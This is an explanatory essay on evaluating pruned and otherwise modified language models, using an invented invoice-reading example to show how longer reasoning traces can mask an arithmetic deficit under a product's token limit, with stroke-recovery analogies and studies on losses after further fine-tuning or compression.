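The company, models and figures in this example are invented. A company has pruned a model that reads invoices and works out what the customer owes. Its standard test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 400 of them about invoices, and both models get 850 right. The test has no token limit, but the product cuts off every response at 500 tokens. An evaluator runs both models on the same software and gets these results:

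| Measurement | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 85% | 85% |
| Invoice questions, free answers, no token limit | 80% | 79% |
| Single sums, answered without reasoning | 96% | 81% |
| Typical trace on invoices both get right | 400 tokens | 640 tokens |
| Invoice questions, free answers, 500-token limit | 77% | 61% |

**Outcome.** On the standard test, the pruned model misses 48 questions that the original got right and correctly answers 48 that the original missed. Only 9 answers change when the evaluator runs the original twice, so pruning has changed the model's behavior. On the invoice questions, the pruned model loses 22 right answers and gains 19, and a fair coin would give a split at least that unfavorable about 38% of the time. Without the answer options, the two models' scores differ by only one point. The two models therefore have equal outcomes, which compensation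 requires.

**Deficit.** The single sums are problems such as 47 × 6, which the models have to answer without writing out any working. The pruned model scores 15 points lower than the original, and the gap stays between 14 and 16 points over three runs with reworded questions. The evaluator reads the wrong answers and finds wrong numbers, not format errors. Both models score 97% at copying the due date from an invoice, also without reasoning, so the pruned model has not become worse at everything.

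**Compensation.** On invoices that both models get right in every run, the pruned model's traces are 60% longer. Most of the extra text is sums worked out digit by digit.

With the 500-token limit, the pruned model loses 18 points and the original loses 3, an extra loss of 15 points with a standard error of about 4. A merely wordy model could also run out of room, so the evaluator checks the 80 questions that the pruned model got right without the limit and wrong with it. Only 9 of the traces contained the right total when they were cut off. The evaluator then prints the total for each line on the invoices, which removes much of the arithmetic. The pruned model's traces are now only 5% longer than the original's, and the extra loss falls to 2 points.

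The signs add up to a masked loss. The pruned model is worse at arithmetic and compensates by writing the sums out. The standard test allows enough space for this but the product doesn't, so users would get the right total 61% of the time, compared with 77% with the original model.

The diagnosis would be different if the pruned model had got 95% of the single sums right. It could then do the arithmetic well but would be writing it out anyway. Users would still get right answers only 61% of the time, so this would still be a masked loss, but one caused by wordiness rather than compensation. The company could try training the model to be brief, which would be risky for a model that needed the extra text.

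Suppose instead that the score on single sums had stayed at 81% but the pruned model had scored 75% under the token limit. The extra loss would be one point, which chance could easily explain. The model would still have a weakness in arithmetic, but 500 tokens would be enough to work around it. The evaluator would find no masked loss for this product, but would record the weakness in case the company lowered the limit.

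### If the work gets done, is anything missing?

Suppose the company raises the limit to 2,000 tokens, and the pruned model goes back to 79% against the original's 80%. It can now do the job, just as a person who multiplies on paper can still multiply, and the company has no reason to care which method it uses. Calling the pruned model deficient assumes that the original's method is the only proper one. But nobody chose that method. Training happened to produce it, and it may include workarounds of its own, such as the backup heads and counterweights that researchers have found in intact networks.

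Research on stroke strengthens this objection. *How deep is your recovery?* (Caronni, Amadei and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who can't move a glass with the affected arm and uses the other one. The patient has recovered if the task is to move the glass, but is compensating if the task is to move it with the affected arm. Some patients also get a hand to the glass by bending the trunk forward instead of straightening the elbow, so the hand's movement has recovered while the elbow's has not. Caronni and colleagues argue that all late recovery from stroke is compensation at the level of single neurons, because the dead cells don't grow back and others take over. If even the best recoveries involve compensation at some level, finding a substitute route can't by itself prove that something is missing.

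The objection is right whenever the substitute route takes few resources and works in every condition of use, because a model with such a route has the capability. Merkt and colleagues similarly write that a person who compensates without bad consequences needs neither a diagnosis nor treatment. Caronni and colleagues would still prefer a treatment that also restores the deeper levels over one that only achieves the same behavior, because they consider the recovery fuller and more robust. An evaluator who wants to reject a model on those grounds should be able to name a condition in which the difference matters.

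The most common sign is that maintaining performance takes extra effort or resources. Merkt and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps up by studying so much that friendships suffer. The hypothetical pruned model uses more tokens. If pruning had made each token 25% cheaper, a trace 60% longer would still cost 20% more than the original model's (1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2), and the company would have been better off not pruning.

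A substitute route may also work over a narrower range than the original one. Ning and colleagues use the term "shallow retention" for compressed models whose total scores remain acceptable after the underlying abilities have weakened, particularly those that depend on fine detail, rare cases or context. Averages can hide much larger losses. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning damaged at least one other capability in 13 of 14 combinations of model and training data. A Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on school math problems. Improvements outnumbered losses by 55 to 30 across the study, so averages hid such collapses. Some of the drop in math may be due to format, because medical training of this kind uses multiple-choice questions, but a user who needed the math would still have noticed it.

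#### When a second modification follows

The most serious risk is that a model with a normal score will perform much worse the next time someone changes it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to math problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of 221 competition problems. Sheikh then trained both on everyday instructions unrelated to math. The version trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other stayed at about 95%. In a harsher test with a higher learning rate, the version trained on repeated solutions scored 59.3% and the other scored 94.7%.

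This result shows that two models with equal scores can differ greatly in what they can withstand. It isn't an example of compensation, because neither version had a known deficit beforehand. The lost accuracy was suppressed rather than erased, since five steps of reasoning training restored nearly all of it. But an evaluator could not have predicted the size of the loss. When Sheikh repeated the harsher test with other sets of problems and new training runs, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, and no measurement taken before the second training explained the variation.

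Compression can have the same effect. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) quantized four models to 4 bits, which raised perplexity by only 1 or 2 points. When they then pruned the quantized models, all 16 combinations they tried collapsed. Models that they pruned first and then quantized remained usable, with a perplexity of about 20. They suggest that 4-bit weights hold too little information to survive pruning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both orders end with a pruned 4-bit model. The pruning software may have handled the 4-bit weights badly. Whatever the cause, the small rise in perplexity after quantization did not predict the collapse after pruning.

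Patients who have recovered from a stroke face a similar risk. *Post-Stroke Recrudescence During the Perioperative Period* (Fadel, Fadel and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which old deficits briefly returned under the strain of an infection, low blood pressure or a sedative, on average almost four years after the stroke. Compensation can still be useful despite this fragility. *Cognitive reserve and its impact on cognitive and functional abilities* followed people after a diagnosis of dementia. Those with more cognitive reserve, the resilience built up through education, work and leisure activities, functioned better at the start but declined faster. Two years later, their cognitive function was still better.

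### When to accept the model and what to report

An evaluator should accept compensated performance if the cost per right answer is acceptable and the modified model matches the original in every planned condition of use, including token limits, tools, languages and input lengths. If anyone is likely to modify the model again, the evaluator should make that change to a copy and repeat the tests. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because other people will quantize and fine-tune them.

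The report should name the conditions of use, because the verdict depends on them. With the 500-token limit, the invented audit could conclude:

> The pruned model has a masked loss. It is worse than the original at single sums (81% correct against 96%) and makes up for this by writing them out. The standard test did not show the loss because it has no token limit. Under the product's 500-token limit, the pruned model answers 61% of invoice questions correctly, while the original answers 77% correctly.

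If the company raises the limit to 2,000 tokens and accepts the extra cost, the same evidence supports a different conclusion:

> The pruned model is accepted for invoice checking with up to 2,000 tokens per response. Its accuracy is within a point of the original's, but its traces are 60% longer. It is worse at single sums and relies on writing them out. It needs retesting before anyone lowers the token limit or modifies the model again.

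Both versions should also give the number of items and repeat runs, the software used, and the other explanations the evaluator tested. An evaluator who found longer traces but never measured a deficit should report only that the traces are longer at equal accuracy and that the cause is unknown.
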